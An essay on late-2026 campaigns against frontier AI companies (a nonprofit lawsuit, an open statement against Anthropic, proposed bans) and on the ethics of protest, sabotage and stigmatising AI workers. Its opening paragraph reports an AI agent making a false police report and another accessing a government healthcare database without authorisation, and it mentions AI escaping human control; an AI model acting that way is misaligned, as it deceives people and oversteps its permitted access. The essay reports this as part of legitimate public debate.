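On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits argue that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm from systems that the companies do not fully understand or reliably control. They cite an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. They also quote the companies' leaders,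 including Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

Old remarks like Altman's show that the companies knew of the danger, but the remarks are poor evidence of how great it is now. The nonprofits also argue that no industry has a right to regulate its own development of such dangerous products, which doesn't depend on exactly how great the danger is. According to Claims Journal, Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies didn't immediately respond. OpenAI had answered Florida's motion by pointing to its pause in training and asking for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". The nonprofits' suit partly meets that objection because it names five companies.

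A week later, just before Anthropic's first public share sale, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organiser, the Center for AI Safety, also objects that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if other companies do not.

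The signatories disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. They include Marcus, who doubts that it will kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that they share a fear of companies that mistake their own power for the good of everyone. An objection to concentrated power can unite people who disagree about the probability of extinction. The objection did not deter investors, though. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that there were more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November and that Anthropic raised over $81 billion in the largest share launch ever.

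Anthropic's best answer to such charges is in Amodei's essays. He says the company has tried to start a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety, and he now wants the whole industry to slow down. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it, so AI is not a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also proposed principles for legislation. This is a reasonable answer to people who think that building AI must be reckless. It only partly answers the complaint about power, because the companies will make most of the choices until such laws exist.

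In October, Bengio (2026) appealed to the companies' staff instead. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he told researchers that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He admitted that he had once ignored warnings because he loved his work. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, since he runs a nonprofit that needs researchers and has more than $200 million in promised funding from Canada and Germany. That interest is relevant to weighing his argument but doesn't refute it.

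Some people had already left AI companies. Benton (2026), who was moving to METR, warns in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that the companies will soon expose the public to more danger than ever before, and that competition makes all of them underinvest in safety. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, describes an open letter that calls for the regulator and asks companies to make AI breaches public. Both efforts are close to what Rawls meant by furthering just arrangements that don't yet exist.

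Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress hasn't passed it. If it did, elected representatives would have made the decision. For Americans, that would answer the complaint about authority, whether or not the ban is a good idea.

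### What may campaigners do?

These campaigners all used lawful means, so none of them needs Delmas's more controversial claim that people may sometimes have a duty to break the law. Rawls accepted civil disobedience against serious injustice, normally after ordinary appeals have failed. He defined it as public, non-violent lawbreaking by people who accept the legal consequences. Protesters who blocked a company's entrance and waited for the police would fit this description. Delmas also defends some secret acts, such as helping people escape slavery, so her account gives more support than Rawls's to an employee who anonymously leaks a test result that managers suppressed.

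However unjust a risk is, campaigners still have duties to other people. A moral constraint forbids committing one wrong even to prevent several, so a strong reason to stop a reckless launch doesn't permit assault, threats or arson. Even if reckless developers are liable to defensive force, as an attacker is, that force has to be necessary, proportionate and likely to work. Courts and legislatures are still open to campaigners, an attack would probably injure people with little or no responsibility for the launch, and a rival could build the same system. For the same reasons, Nozick's possible exception to constraints in catastrophic cases does little to justify sabotage.

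A saboteur would also be acting on a private estimate of the danger and imposing the result on everyone else, which is what campaigners accuse the companies of doing. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg have described a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse". If 100 people independently consider a drastic act that would do harm, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it justified, the chance that at least one will go ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Public debate and lawful procedures guard against this because they don't leave the decision to whoever is most confident.

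Campaigners also have to be honest. Someone who presents Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" as a 25% chance of extinction may win support, but keeps people from judging the risk for themselves. If the complaint against the companies is that they have denied the public a proper say, misleading the public makes the problem worse.

Proportionality applies to lawful demands too. An order against all new models would also block some that pose no serious danger, and patients who might have benefited from them have done nothing wrong. Florida's demand for outside oversight is narrower. If the injustice is only that companies decide alone, oversight would largely correct it. Justifying a complete halt also requires arguing that the danger is too great for anyone to authorise at present. The nonprofits argue this, so the case for their remedy depends on evidence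 about the risk as well as on who has the right to decide.

### Should AI workers face moral stigma?

Some people who fear AI want society to see a job at an AI company as shameful, the way many people now see a job at a tobacco company. They argue that years of polite discussion haven't slowed the companies, and that shame could offset the high salaries that help staff ignore their doubts. They also think nobody will believe a warning of extinction from someone who treats the people risking it as ordinary colleagues.

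The argument about credibility is weak. A doctor can sincerely warn that alcohol kills people without shunning brewers. The argument about salaries is better, since stigma could make it harder for a company to recruit. But stigma would probably drive away the most conscientious people first. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 researchers worry about safety. If stigma makes half of the worried researchers leave but only a tenth of the others, 15 worried researchers and 63 others remain. Losing 22 people may slow the company down, but the share who worry about safety has fallen from 30% to 19%. If the company fills the vacancies with people who don't care about the stigma, it will work just as fast but less carefully.

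Stigma also falls on people regardless of what they know or do. An executive who approves a launch despite serious warnings deserves severe criticism. A junior engineer who has weighed the evidence and thinks the danger is small may be mistaken without being wicked, and a safety researcher may be preventing harm. Calling them all evil makes it harder for them to change their minds or report what they have seen. Bengio asks researchers to leave but says he isn't passing judgement on those who stay, because they have information and resources that outsiders lack.

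Critics can be harsh about the work itself. They can tell a friend at an AI company that the project is reckless, refuse to help with it, and ask what would make the friend resign. If they turn out to be wrong about the danger, they can withdraw an argument much more easily than they can repair the life of someone they persuaded others to shun.
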